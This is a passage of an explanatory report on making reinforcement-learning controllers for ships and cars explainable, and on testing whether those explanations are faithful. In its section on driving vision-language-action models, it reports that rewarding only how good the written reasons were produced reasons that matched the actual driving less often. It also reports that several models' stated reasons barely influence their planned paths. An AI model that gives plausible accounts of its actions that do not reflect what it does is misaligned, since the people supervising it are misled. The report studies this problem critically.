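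With the 681-leaf tree, Gjærum and colleagues found that errors were usually highest at the start of a run, far from the harbour. The tree and the controller differed most visibly in runs where the controller failed. They suggest that the tree may have had too little data from those situations, that the situations may need a more detailed tree, or that the controller may never have found a proper strategy for them. This is a problem for an officer or an investigator, who most needs an explanation when the controller is failing. Gjærum and colleagues sensibly propose alerting a supervisor when the tree and the controller disagree, which might be more useful than the scores even though the alert wouldn't explain anything.

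In the run that Gjærum and colleagues plotted for the 681-leaf tree, the scores changed quickly from about step 250 until the ship reached the berth at around step 750. After that the ship stayed almost still, and the tree gave most weight to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores were correct, because those inputs were among the few still changing. But the formula measures how much each input contributes to a command, not to a change in the command, so an input that stays constant can still be the main reason a thruster is pushing.

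A tree is easier to read than a network only if it is small. The 312-leaf tree contains 1,560 formulas with a total of 14,040 weights and constants. An engineer can trace one decision through at most 12 questions and then inspect five formulas, which is an advantage over the network. But Gjærum and colleagues consider all their trees, including the one with 100 leaves, too large for anyone to grasp as a whole. They conclude that the choice among them should be based on accuracy.

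There is little outside evidence on whether the scores are right or useful. The master's thesis *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* found that a tree's scores looked comparable to SHAP's for a path-following controller. This is mildly reassuring, though two methods can agree and both misdescribe the controller. As for usefulness, Gjærum's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning in robotics*, still presents the two displays as suggestions, and nobody seems to have published a user test of them since.

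### Letting the tree steer

If a tree could dock the ship as well as the network, it could replace the network. Gjærum and colleagues point out that the scores would then certainly describe the model steering the ship. The constant, the path and the choice of zero would still cause problems. Their trees aren't good enough for this. They can dock the ship from some starting points, but the network performs better, and the 681-leaf tree hit an obstacle about 3% more often.

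*Policy distillation* trains a simple model, the *student*, to take over from a complicated one, the *teacher*, which here is the network. A student fitted only to recordings of the teacher at work tends to go wrong once it is in control, even if it matches the teacher almost perfectly on the teacher's own runs. Suppose the student turns a thruster slightly too far and the ship drifts two metres closer to the quay than the teacher would ever have taken it. The recordings contain no examples from there, so the student's next command is likely to be worse, and the ship drifts further and may crash.

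An algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, fixes this by letting the student steer, recording the states it reaches, and using the teacher to find the right action in each. It then adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new student and repeats the process.

The Trondheim group used a similar idea for the 681-leaf tree, letting it steer and taking further samples from the runs that failed. For the 312-leaf tree they used only the network's own runs, because the ordered questions gave good accuracy without the extra rounds. That is reasonable for a tree that only explains the network while the network steers, since the network then determines which states occur. But it prepares a tree poorly for steering, which may partly explain why this one docks less well than the network despite its small errors. Even a tree that only explains would lack examples if wind or an officer's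 intervention put the ship somewhere unusual.

DAgger treats all mistakes alike. In *VIPER*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, give more weight to states in which a mistake would be costly. The weight of a state is

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return to expect if the teacher chooses the action, and the second term is the return after the worst possible action. In open water, the teacher's choice might lead to a return of 100 and the worst action to 99, because there is plenty of time to recover. Beside the quay the figures might be 100 and 20. The weights are then 1 and 80, so VIPER draws the state beside the quay 80 times as often when it assembles the data for the next tree. After a set number of rounds it keeps the tree that performed best. Where the teacher has no $Q$ function, as with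 PPO, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to each action.

Their theoretical argument shows why average agreement is a poor guide. They construct a small problem in which one student differs from the teacher in only a tiny share of states and earns no reward, while another differs often and earns almost the full reward. The outcome depends on whether the differences fall in critical states. If the student is accurate there, the guaranteed limit on its losses grows in proportion to the length of the run. DAgger's limit can grow with the square of the length, so doubling the run could quadruple it. Likewise, an average error of 2% in a docking tree doesn't show how much of the error occurs beside the quay.

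Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on a version of the video game Pong, on a simpler game based on it, and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. The trees earned perfect scores with fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth as many as DAgger's. A tree of that size is still hard to read, but software can check it exhaustively. In the simpler game, a solver found a starting position from which the tree would lose. After making the paddle slightly longer, the researchers proved that the tree never loses. Such a proof would be very valuable to a safety assessor, but it applies only to the tree, so the tree has to do the steering itself rather than serve as a surrogate for a network that does.

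Later research shows some limits to replacing a controller with a decision tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports that the distilled policy performs poorly whenever a tree approximates the teacher poorly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Trimming a tree after building it can help. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard (2024) trimmed trees that imitate a controller's $Q$ values, and the trimmed trees matched the controller more closely.

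VIPER's trees also have a single fixed action in each leaf. This works when the choices are left, right or stay, but it works poorly for thrusters. For example, a tree balancing a pole might only be able to push left or right with a force of 0.5. When the pole leans slightly to the right, a network might respond with a force of 0.01, but the tree has to use 0.5, which sends the pole past upright. The tree then pushes just as hard the other way, and the cycle repeats indefinitely, which engineers call *chattering*.

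In a student project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that balanced a simulated pole. The tree applied at most seven yes-or-no tests, so it could produce no more than 128 different forces. To give it examples of recovery from near-failures, they added random disturbances to the network's actions while recording. Both controllers kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, so counting successes alone would not have distinguished them. But the tree reversed the direction of its push rapidly where the network had acted smoothly, and Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could cause severe wear in real machinery.

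Al-Tamari and Kadour kept their tree small by giving it an extra input that combines the pole's angle with how fast it is falling. Without it, a tree that tests one quantity at a time needs many small steps to approximate a diagonal boundary. Docking presents the same difficulty, because whether a ship is too close to the quay depends on both its speed and its distance. Linear formulas in the leaves help with both problems. They let the command shrink gradually as the ship nears its target, though the command can still jump at the border between two leaves.

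A tree can also help explain a controller without supplying the commands. Gjærum and colleagues used the 312-leaf tree to search for a nearby state in which the docking controller would act differently, which supports explanations such as "if the ship had been slower, the thruster would have pushed less". They then ran the original network on that state and reported its command. The search took 0.036 seconds on average. The reported command is correct because it comes from the controller itself, but an inaccurate tree can still make the search miss a closer state or return one that no real ship could be in.

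## Can a controller say what it is aiming at and what it rejected?

The scores on the Trondheim displays relate a thruster command to the controller's inputs. But an officer who sees a ship turn unexpectedly is more likely to wonder why it didn't hold its course. A *contrastive explanation* addresses why the controller chose one action rather than another, which requires comparing the consequences of both.

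### Splitting the reward into parts

The reward may provide the comparison, because it is usually a sum of terms that the designers can name, such as fuel use and harsh acceleration for the Nashville cruise controller. Training normally adds these terms together at every step, so the learned $Q$ function gives only a total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed keeping the terms separate in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019).

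Let $r_c$ be the reward from part $c$, so that the whole reward is the sum of the $r_c$. The return is a sum of rewards over time, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The $Q$ function therefore splits in the same way:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\sum_c r_{c,t+k}\Big]=\sum_c\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{c,t+k}\Big]=\sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

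Each $Q^\pi_c$ is the return to expect from one part of the reward if the controller takes action $a$ now and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards. To compare two actions, subtract part by part:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive $\Delta_c$ is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason for $a_2$. Juozapaitis and colleagues draw the differences as a bar chart.

Suppose another ship is crossing from the right. The COLREGs require the controller's ship to give way and, if circumstances allow, to avoid crossing ahead of the other ship. The controller turns to starboard to pass behind, and the officer asks why it didn't hold its course and cross ahead.

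| Part of the reward | Turn and pass behind | Hold course and cross ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | −4 | −10 | +6 |
| Rule compliance | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Delay | −11 | −3 | −8 |
| Total | −16 | −21 | +5 |

The turn costs more time, but it does better on collision risk and on the rules, and comes out five points ahead.

Three bars are easy to read, but some rewards have more than ten parts. For these, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which consists of two sets. The first, $\text{MSX}^+$, is the smallest set of favourable parts whose differences add up to more than $d$, the total size of the differences that count against the chosen action. In the example, $d$ is 8. Neither 7 nor 6 is enough alone, so the set must contain both rule compliance and collision risk, which add up to 13.

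The second half, $\text{MSX}^-$, shows why all of those reasons are needed. If $v$ is the sum of the reasons in $\text{MSX}^+$ without the weakest one, $\text{MSX}^-$ is the smallest set of unfavourable parts whose sizes add up to more than $v$. Here the weakest reason is collision risk. Without it, $v$ is 7, which is less than the delay of 8. The ship therefore turned because turning was safer and followed the rules, and it took both reasons to outweigh the delay.

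A sufficient explanation can still leave out something important. Suppose the turn causes a slightly shorter delay, which counts against it by 6 points instead of 8. Rule compliance alone now outweighs the delay, so the shortened explanation becomes "to follow the rules, despite the delay". It omits collision risk, even though that favours the turn as strongly as before. An officer could easily conclude that there had been little danger, so it would be better to show all three bars.

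Each score combines how likely an outcome is with how heavily the designers penalised it, so the officer should not read it as a probability either. A collision score of −10 could mean a small chance of a heavily penalised collision or a near certainty of passing slightly too close. If the designers had doubled the collision penalty, the same manoeuvre would score −20 without being any more dangerous.

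### Learning parts that fit together

The sum above is valid only if all its parts refer to the same future behaviour. An older method trains each part by separate Q-learning, so each part is calculated as if every later action will be the best one for that part alone. The delay score is then based on the ship taking the quickest route after the turn, while the collision score is based on it keeping well away from all other vessels. The ship cannot do both, so the total is too optimistic.

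Juozapaitis and colleagues show the effect in a small grid world containing gold bars and a treasure chest that ends the game. A controller trained in this way stopped directly below the chest and pushed against a wall until time ran out. The treasure score for pushing was about as high as for taking the chest, because it was calculated as if the controller would take the chest next. The gold score was calculated as if the controller would go to the gold instead. Pushing against the wall therefore got credit for both rewards, although the controller reached neither.

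Their remedy is to choose the next action once, for all parts together, and to update every part with it:

$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a') \qquad\qquad Q_c(s,a)\ \text{moves towards}\ r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})$$

The parts provably converge to the correct values when a table stores one value for every state and action, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. In the grid world, where the correct values could be computed, the method's estimates came very close to them.

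They also trained controllers to land a simulated spacecraft. The designers of that task had added *shaping rewards*, small rewards that guide learning, for behaviour such as slowing down and approaching the landing pad. These rewards determined nearly every decision near the ground, where one would expect the penalty for crashing to matter most. If a docking ship stops short of the quay, a similar chart could show a developer whether the obstacle penalty outweighs the reward for reaching the berth. In another case, the predicted value of a penalty was large and positive, which should be impossible. The researchers traced this to an error in the optimiser that adjusts the network, which they probably would not have found from the total alone.

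These were case studies by the method's developers. In *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed bars of this kind to lay people.

The method suits controllers that choose the action with the highest $Q$. For a controller trained with PPO, like those in Nashville and Trondheim, the developers would have to train a $Q_c$ for each term of the reward on the finished policy. The chart would then show estimates of what each action leads to, but the network would not have used those estimates to choose its action.

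### What would have had to be different

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the situation that would have led to another action, such as "if the other ship had been 400 metres further away, the controller would have held its course". To find one, a program searches for the state $s'$ that is closest to the real state $s$ and in which the controller takes the alternative action:

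$$\min_{s'}\ \text{distance}(s,s') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(s')=a_2$$

This is the search that Gjærum and colleagues guided with their tree. It needs no simulator, only a controller that the program can run on any state. But someone has to define "closest". The explanation may mention heading if 100 metres counts as much as one degree, but distance if the weighting is different. The search must also change related inputs together, because a ship can't be 400 metres further away on the same course and speed and still pass at the same time.

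Whether another action would have been better is a separate question, and answering it requires predicting what would have followed. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a test of causal reasoning for driving models, separates two kinds of prediction. An *intervention* is a prediction of, for example, what the car would do if the light turned red. A *counterfactual*, in the paper's stricter sense, starts from a car that did drive on and predicts whether it would still have done so if the light had been red. This requires keeping everything else about the event the same, including things nobody observed, such as what the other drivers intended.

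Chembu and colleagues also sort the objects in a scene by their effect on the car. A green light is *active* if removing it would change how the car is moving. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is *dormant*, because they don't affect the car now but could within half a second by stepping out. A parked van is a *distractor* if it doesn't affect the car now and couldn't within that time. An explanation of why the car is driving on should mention the light and leave out the van. But it could also correctly leave out the pedestrian, whom the person supervising the car would probably rather know about.

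### Predicted paths and policy summaries

A *predicted trajectory* shows where the vehicle is expected to go. To compute it, a program runs the controller on the present state, uses a simulator or a learned model to compute the next state, and repeats. Small errors can build up at each step, and the program must also predict how other traffic will move. If it assumes that other ships will hold their course, the predicted path will be wrong as soon as one of them gives way.

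Showing only the controller's planned path makes its intention transparent but doesn't explain the choice. Adding the predicted path of the rejected manoeuvre makes the display a contrastive explanation. The officer in the example could then see that crossing ahead would have taken the ship within, say, 200 metres of the other vessel's bow. Researchers have tested a contrastive display on marine officers. Predicting the rejected path requires an extra assumption about whether, after the first few seconds, the controller takes over again or the ship continues that manoeuvre.

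A *policy summary* is a global explanation that shows what the controller does in a few selected states. One way to select them is by the gap in value between the best and worst available actions, which is essentially the weight that VIPER uses. Other summaries use the states from which a viewer could best reconstruct the rest of the policy. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows viewers both what the controller does in the chosen states and the kinds of reward its actions are likely to bring there.

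A summary can only include states that someone collected. A summary made from the windless Trondheim simulation would contain no windy dockings and no warning that they were missing. Selecting dramatic moments can also hide a fault that shows up in ordinary ones, so an assessor could use a summary to decide what to test but not to judge how often the controller fails.

### Dividing the danger among ships

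*Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (Yoshioka and Hashimoto, 2024) applies several of these ideas to an RL controller trained in simulation to steer a 340-metre ship towards a waypoint without hitting other ships. The controller sets the rudder every five seconds, to at most five degrees either way. The reward favours heading for the waypoint and penalises the controller when another ship enters a zone around its own ship, from about 2.2 km ahead to 0.5 km astern. The penalty is higher if the danger is growing.

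Their algorithm trains two networks. The *actor* chooses the rudder angle and the *critic* estimates $Q$. Yoshioka and Hashimoto built the critic from separate pieces, one for the waypoint and one for each other ship $i$:

$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{wp}}(s^{\text{wp}},a)+\sum_i Q_{\text{ca}}(s^{i},a)$$

The waypoint piece receives data only about the waypoint, and each ship's piece receives data only about that ship. A display can then colour each ship by its score, which is lower for more dangerous ships. The same network scores every ship, so the number of ships can vary.

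Unlike Juozapaitis and colleagues, who train each part on its own reward, Yoshioka and Hashimoto train only the sum, on the combined reward, and rely on the separate inputs to divide it sensibly. This means nobody has to design a reward for each part. But the waypoint part has no data about other ships, so it can't account for the detour that a particular ship will cause. At least some of the detour's effect has to appear in that ship's own score, which then measures inconvenience as well as danger. The sum also can't represent combinations, such as an otherwise harmless ship that blocks the escape route from another.

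Yoshioka and Hashimoto infer what a turn is for by comparing each piece's score for the chosen rudder angle with its score for sailing straight ahead. This is a contrastive explanation with a fixed alternative. In one simulated encounter, the ship turned right after 600 seconds, and the collision scores improved. At 750 seconds it turned left, and the waypoint score rose while the collision scores fell. They interpreted this as a return to the route that slightly increased the danger.

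Yoshioka and Hashimoto also gave the actor an attention mechanism, which assigns each ship a weight in the decision. The weights always add up to 1, so if only one ship is nearby, it gets all the attention even when it poses no threat. In one encounter, an overtaking ship kept nearly all the attention after the danger had passed. To correct for this, they multiply each ship's attention by its collision score and call the product "intention". Intention agreed with the comparison of scores at around 600 seconds, but not between 200 and 500 seconds. At least one of them must have described the controller's purpose poorly during that interval, but the experiment does not show which.

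The tests used simulated encounters with up to six other ships. In the encounters the paper plots, no other ship entered the zone around the controller's own ship. The paper concludes that seafarers could understand the system, but no seafarers tested it, and the comparison of its two measures is left to future work with experts. The reward contains no term for the COLREGs, so an officer can't learn from the explanations whether a turn complied with them.

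### Letting a language model question a simulator

Bars and coloured ships still leave the reader to put the reason into words. A language model can write a fluent reason for almost anything, so it needs facts to work from. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, have it obtain them from a driving simulator. Their system, AXIS, works in five steps:

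1. A user asks about a car, for example why it slowed down.
2. The program turns the road layout, the recorded positions and the actions of the vehicles into text for the language model.
3. The language model chooses a query. It can add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently from a given moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing.
4. The simulator runs the changed scene, and the language model drafts an explanation from the result.
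5. The last two steps repeat until the language model stops or reaches a limit, and it then writes a final explanation from everything it has collected.

If a query removes a van and the car no longer slows, the van was a cause of the slowing. If a query instead forces the car to keep its speed and the car hits the van, slowing prevented a collision, but this doesn't show that the controller slowed because of the van. It might have slowed for a bend and avoided the van by luck.

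The simulator must let the program override any vehicle and restart from any moment. It must also run the real controller, because otherwise the answers would describe a different one. Finally, it needs a policy for how everyone else on the road behaves. That policy is simple to supply in a test where the researchers control all the vehicles, but an investigator would have to guess how the real van's driver would have reacted.

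Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. The vehicles seem to have been controlled by search-based planners rather than RL controllers. Compared with simpler prompting, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five language models tested, and accuracy at predicting a vehicle's goal by 23% for four of them. Another language model judged the explanations and predicted the goals, so the results don't show that a person would understand the vehicle better.

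### Driving models that give a reason before they act

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce both a written reason and a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes one in which a language model receives images and the car's recent motion and writes a short reason, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A separate network, the decoder, then generates a path for the next six seconds. Writing the reason takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds per decision.

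The model first learned by imitation, from example reasons that human annotators and other language models wrote using recordings of real driving. They had to pick causes from the two seconds before a manoeuvre, to rule out later events. Even so, each example is an observer's reconstruction of why a car moved as it did, so the model learns to write plausible reconstructions.

NVIDIA then tuned the model with RL. For each scene, the model produces several reasons and paths, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. One reward is a grade from 0 to 5 that a larger language model gives the reason after comparing it with a reference. Another depends on the path, including how close it is to the recorded drive and whether it involves a collision. A third is for agreement between the reason and the path.

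To measure agreement, a program converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left". It extracts the intended behaviour from the text and compares the two by fixed rules. The score is 1 if both speed and steering match. Otherwise it is 0, including when the program can't interpret the text. NVIDIA compared different combinations of rewards on a small version of the model:

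| Training | Grade for the reason | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| RL, rewarding the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| RL, rewarding the reason and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| RL, with an added safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the reasons improved but matched the driving less often. Anyone who judged the models by their text alone would have preferred the one whose reasons matched its driving less often.

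The reward for agreement fixed this, but a match doesn't prove that the reason caused the path, because both could come from the same images. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the decoder in the Alpamayo models uses everything the language model has processed, including the images and the car's past motion as well as the reason. It could therefore plan a path around the barriers without using the sentence about them. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, treats this shortcut as a general risk, because going straight from images to a path is easier to learn than going through text. The reward can't rule out the shortcut, since it is the same whether the model fits the path to the reason or the reason to the path.

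Changing the reason and leaving the images alone is a more direct test. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They negated the stated decision, rewrote it as a different one, or replaced it with a decision from another scene, and measured how far the path moved. Since any new wording might move it a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

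$$\text{effect of the edit}=D(\text{edited},\text{original})-D(\text{paraphrased},\text{original})$$

where $D$ is the average distance between two paths. For scale, they also blanked out the cameras. The table shows three models on the same set of recorded drives. The second column counts only scenes in which the reason mentioned a movement to the left or right.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of editing the reason | Effect of blanking the cameras |
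|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.04–0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.07–0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.48–0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's reasons nearly always match its path, and on a second set of scenes they matched in 187 of 202. Yet changing a reason's content barely shifts the path. Deleting the text shifts it more, so the decoder seems to depend on having some text but not much on its content. A likely explanation for the match is that AutoVLA also receives driving instructions. If it is instructed to turn left, both the text and the path can follow the instruction without either affecting the other.

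Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its path responds more to the content of the reason, but at most about a fifth as much as to the cameras, and it ends on the stated side about half the time, as chance would predict. The measure may partly explain the second result, because many of the reasons describe small movements within a lane, and a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right still ends up on the right. The measure uses the path's endpoint, so the figures aren't comparable with NVIDIA's agreement score, which checks the actions along the path.

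Manalu and colleagues say the two Alpamayo models they tested share a design and differ only in the last stage of training, which included RL for Alpamayo-1.5 but not for their copy of Alpamayo-R1. If so, RL made the path depend more on the reason but did not make the stated side more accurate. Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons and found that the path did not depend on them, but they tested only one scene, so the larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues deserves more weight.

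Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object cited in a model's stated reason. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the text reflects what the cameras record. But the path didn't always follow the new reason. In one case the text changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left for another vehicle, while the path stayed almost the same. A driver who believed the text would have expected the car on the wrong side of the lane. NVIDIA's rule for scoring agreement could perhaps run in the car and suppress any sentence that contradicts the planned path, though it would still let through a sentence that matched the path but had no influence on it.

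A supervisor might also want to ask such a model what it would have done in other circumstances. Chembu and colleagues put 7,285 questions about causes and alternatives to 13 models, ten of them built for driving. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 70.6% for the general model they matched it with and 45.8% for random guessing. Answers that the program couldn't interpret counted as wrong, so formatting may explain part of the gap. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had a correlation of only −0.1 with how closely the planned path followed the real one. A model that drives well may therefore still give poor answers about its driving, and changing the scene in a simulator to see what the controller does is a safer way to answer "what if" questions.

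## How can one tell whether an explanation is true?

Alpamayo-1.5 gives reasons that sound like a careful driver's, but its path ends on the side those reasons state only about half the time, so sounding right is poor evidence that an explanation is true. Older theories of explanation offer little help. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) points out that these theories favour simple, widely applicable explanations but assume that the explanation is true. One cannot assume this when explaining an RL controller, because many methods explain only an approximation of the controller.

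### What researchers measure

Surveys use different names for the criteria for judging explanations. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides these criteria by whether they depend on human feedback. The table applies the same division to a longer list, which includes criteria from Milani and colleagues and from Gyevnar and Towers.

| Criterion | Question | Needs people? |
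|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the explanation match what the controller computes or does? | No |
| Performance | How well does the vehicle do if the explaining model takes over? | No |
| Stability | Do similar situations get similar explanations? | No |
| Sparsity | How few inputs or rules does the explanation use? | No |
| Running time | How long does the explanation take to compute? | No |
| Comprehensibility | Can the reader understand it? | Yes |
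| Cognitive load | How much mental effort does it take? | Yes |
| Relevancy | Does it give this particular reader any insight? | Yes |
| Preferability | Do readers like it better than the alternatives? | Yes |
| Actionability | Does it change what people correctly do? | Yes |

Some researchers use a formula instead of people even for the lower half of the table. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), which isn't about RL, scores comprehensibility by how closely an explanation resembles the original input, on the assumption that people understand familiar things more easily. The paper also notes that an explanation that only shows the unmodified input is easy to understand but reveals nothing about the model.

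A feature attribution can be called stable if it keeps listing the same main inputs, or only if their scores also stay similar. Suppose an explanation lists distance and speed as the main inputs, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and a second later lists the same inputs with scores of 0.3 and 0.7. It is stable in the first sense but not the second. Stability is not always desirable, because the reasons for a controller's actions may differ on either side of a threshold, and an explanation that stays the same across it is then wrong.

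Qing and colleagues also describe stability tests that disturb the controller's own parameters. These tests need careful interpretation, because if researchers scramble the network until it steers differently and the explanation doesn't change, the explanation can't have depended on what the network learned.

Sparse explanations are easier to read. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prefers a mask that marks a few parts of the state to one that marks everything. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which covers neural network theory in general, warns that pushing harder for sparsity can make an explanation look cleaner while discarding information it needs to be faithful.

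Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017 that researchers evaluate explanations at three levels. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) describes *application-grounded* evaluation as testing explanations in context with their end users, who on a ship might be officers supervising a docking. *Human-grounded* evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting a ship's next move on a screen. *Functionally grounded* evaluation computes a measure, such as fidelity, without involving people. It is the cheapest of the three, and it can catch false explanations that people understand and like.

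Gyevnar and Towers complain that the field overwhelmingly prefers to measure fidelity and performance. For controllers that people are meant to read directly, such as small decision trees and programs, researchers measure performance far more often than fidelity. Qing and colleagues list 21 such works. All 21 report how well the controller performs and describe the explanations in the paper's own words. One measures fidelity, one measures robustness, and one asks users to predict something. Fidelity matters less when the readable model is itself the controller, but several of these works produced that model by converting a neural network.

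### Comparing actions

*Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* distinguishes external from internal fidelity. Roughly, external fidelity is about whether an explanation reproduces the model's decisions, and internal fidelity is about whether it reflects how the model reaches them. External fidelity is much easier to measure. For $N$ recorded states, run the controller $\pi$ and the surrogate $\hat\pi$ on each one and average the difference:

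$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\pi(s_i)-\hat\pi(s_i)\right|$$

The error figures for the Trondheim docking trees are of this kind. If the controller picks from a list of actions, researchers count how often the two choices agree. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tests its masks by counting how often the controller would still choose the same action if the choice depended only on the marked parts of the state.

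Written explanations can also be scored for fidelity. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) turns policies into text made of conditions, each with a set number of levels. Average fidelity was 74.7% with two levels and 80.2% with five, but the five-level explanations were more than a third longer and left more conditions uncovered. Using seven levels didn't help. Even at the best setting, the explanations therefore miss a good deal of what the policies do, and a reader can't tell from the text which parts are wrong.

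An average also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose someone records 10,000 states from a series of dockings, 9,900 in open water and 100 beside the quay, and tests two surrogates for the bow thruster.

| | Error in open water | Error beside the quay | Average error | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 0.5 kN | 40 kN | 0.9 kN | 18.2 kN |
| Surrogate B | 2 kN | 2 kN | 2.0 kN | 2.0 kN |

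By the ordinary average, A looks more than twice as good as B. But its figure for the thruster is off by 40 kN in the only place where the ship could hit something. The last column weights each state by how costly a mistake there would be:

$$E_w = \frac{\sum_i w(s_i)\left|\pi(s_i)-\hat\pi(s_i)\right|}{\sum_i w(s_i)}$$

Using weights of 1 in open water and 80 beside the quay, as in the earlier illustration of VIPER, reverses the ranking. The same problem occurs on roads. If another car crosses in front in 20 of 10,000 recorded moments, a surrogate that never brakes for crossing cars can still agree with the controller 99.8% of the time.

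VIPER takes its weights from the controller's own estimates of future reward, which may be wrong in the rare states that matter. A simpler remedy is to have a seafarer or safety engineer choose important situations in advance, and then to report the error for each one separately, along with the largest error found there. Nobody then has to rely on an average over all situations.

### Letting the surrogate drive

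Researchers can also put the surrogate in control and compare returns:

$$\Delta J = J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi), \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Saulières reports that Rosenfeld proposed four measures for explainable AI: the difference in performance, the simplicity of the surrogate, the number of elements in an explanation, and stability. Surrogate A would probably do badly on the first measure, because a 40 kN error beside the quay can cause a collision.

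A surrogate can earn nearly the same return as the controller and still explain it badly. Suppose a moored boat lies in the middle of the approach. The controller passes it to the left and the surrogate to the right, and both dock safely in the same time. Their returns are equal, but an officer who used the surrogate to predict the ship's course would expect the wrong turn. Return is the right measure for a surrogate that will replace the controller, but one that will explain it has to take the same action in the same situation.

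*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* tests written explanations in the same way, by checking whether following them completes the task. This rules out explanations that are too vague or contradictory to act on. As with the moored boat, an explanation could pass this test even if the controller doesn't follow it.

### Removing what the explanation marks as important

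A feature attribution produces no actions, so there is nothing to compare with the controller's. Researchers instead remove the inputs with the highest scores and see what changes. Let $f(x)$ be the command in state $x$. Let $x_{-k}$ be the same state with the $k$ top-scoring inputs replaced by stand-in values, and $x_{+k}$ the state with only those $k$ inputs left intact. If the scores are right,

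$$\left|f(x)-f(x_{-k})\right| \text{ should be large and } \left|f(x)-f(x_{+k})\right| \text{ should be small,}$$

even when $k$ is small. The left-hand test is called *deletion* and the right-hand one *insertion*. In the earlier SHAP example, deleting distance lowers the command from 45 to 15 kN, while deleting speed lowers it only to 25 kN, so an explanation that ranks distance first passes. One that ranks speed first fails.

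Saulières describes an insertion test that uses the board game Connect4. The computer player sees only the cells that an attribution method marks as important, and the researchers measure whether it can still win. The player should win more games when the method chooses better cells.

To test an explanation over a whole run, researchers can measure the effect on the return instead of the effect on one command. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the common way to measure fidelity in RL. Researchers disturb the inputs or moments that the explanation marks as critical, and score the explanation by how much performance drops. They may also disturb those it treats as unimportant, which should make little difference. Two methods are comparable only if researchers disturb the same number of inputs or moments for each.

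Suppose a docking normally earns 100 points and the explanation marks 50 moments as critical. Random thrust during those moments cuts the return to 40, while random thrust during 50 others cuts it only to 90, so the explanation would score well. But the critical moments are probably those beside the quay, where random thrust would ruin any docking. A harbour pilot could have marked them without examining the controller. The drop in return shows that the moments mattered to the outcome, but not why the controller acted as it did.

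The values that replace deleted inputs can also create impossible states, as they do in LIME and SHAP. These methods can therefore score well on a deletion test that uses similar replacement values because they share the test's error.

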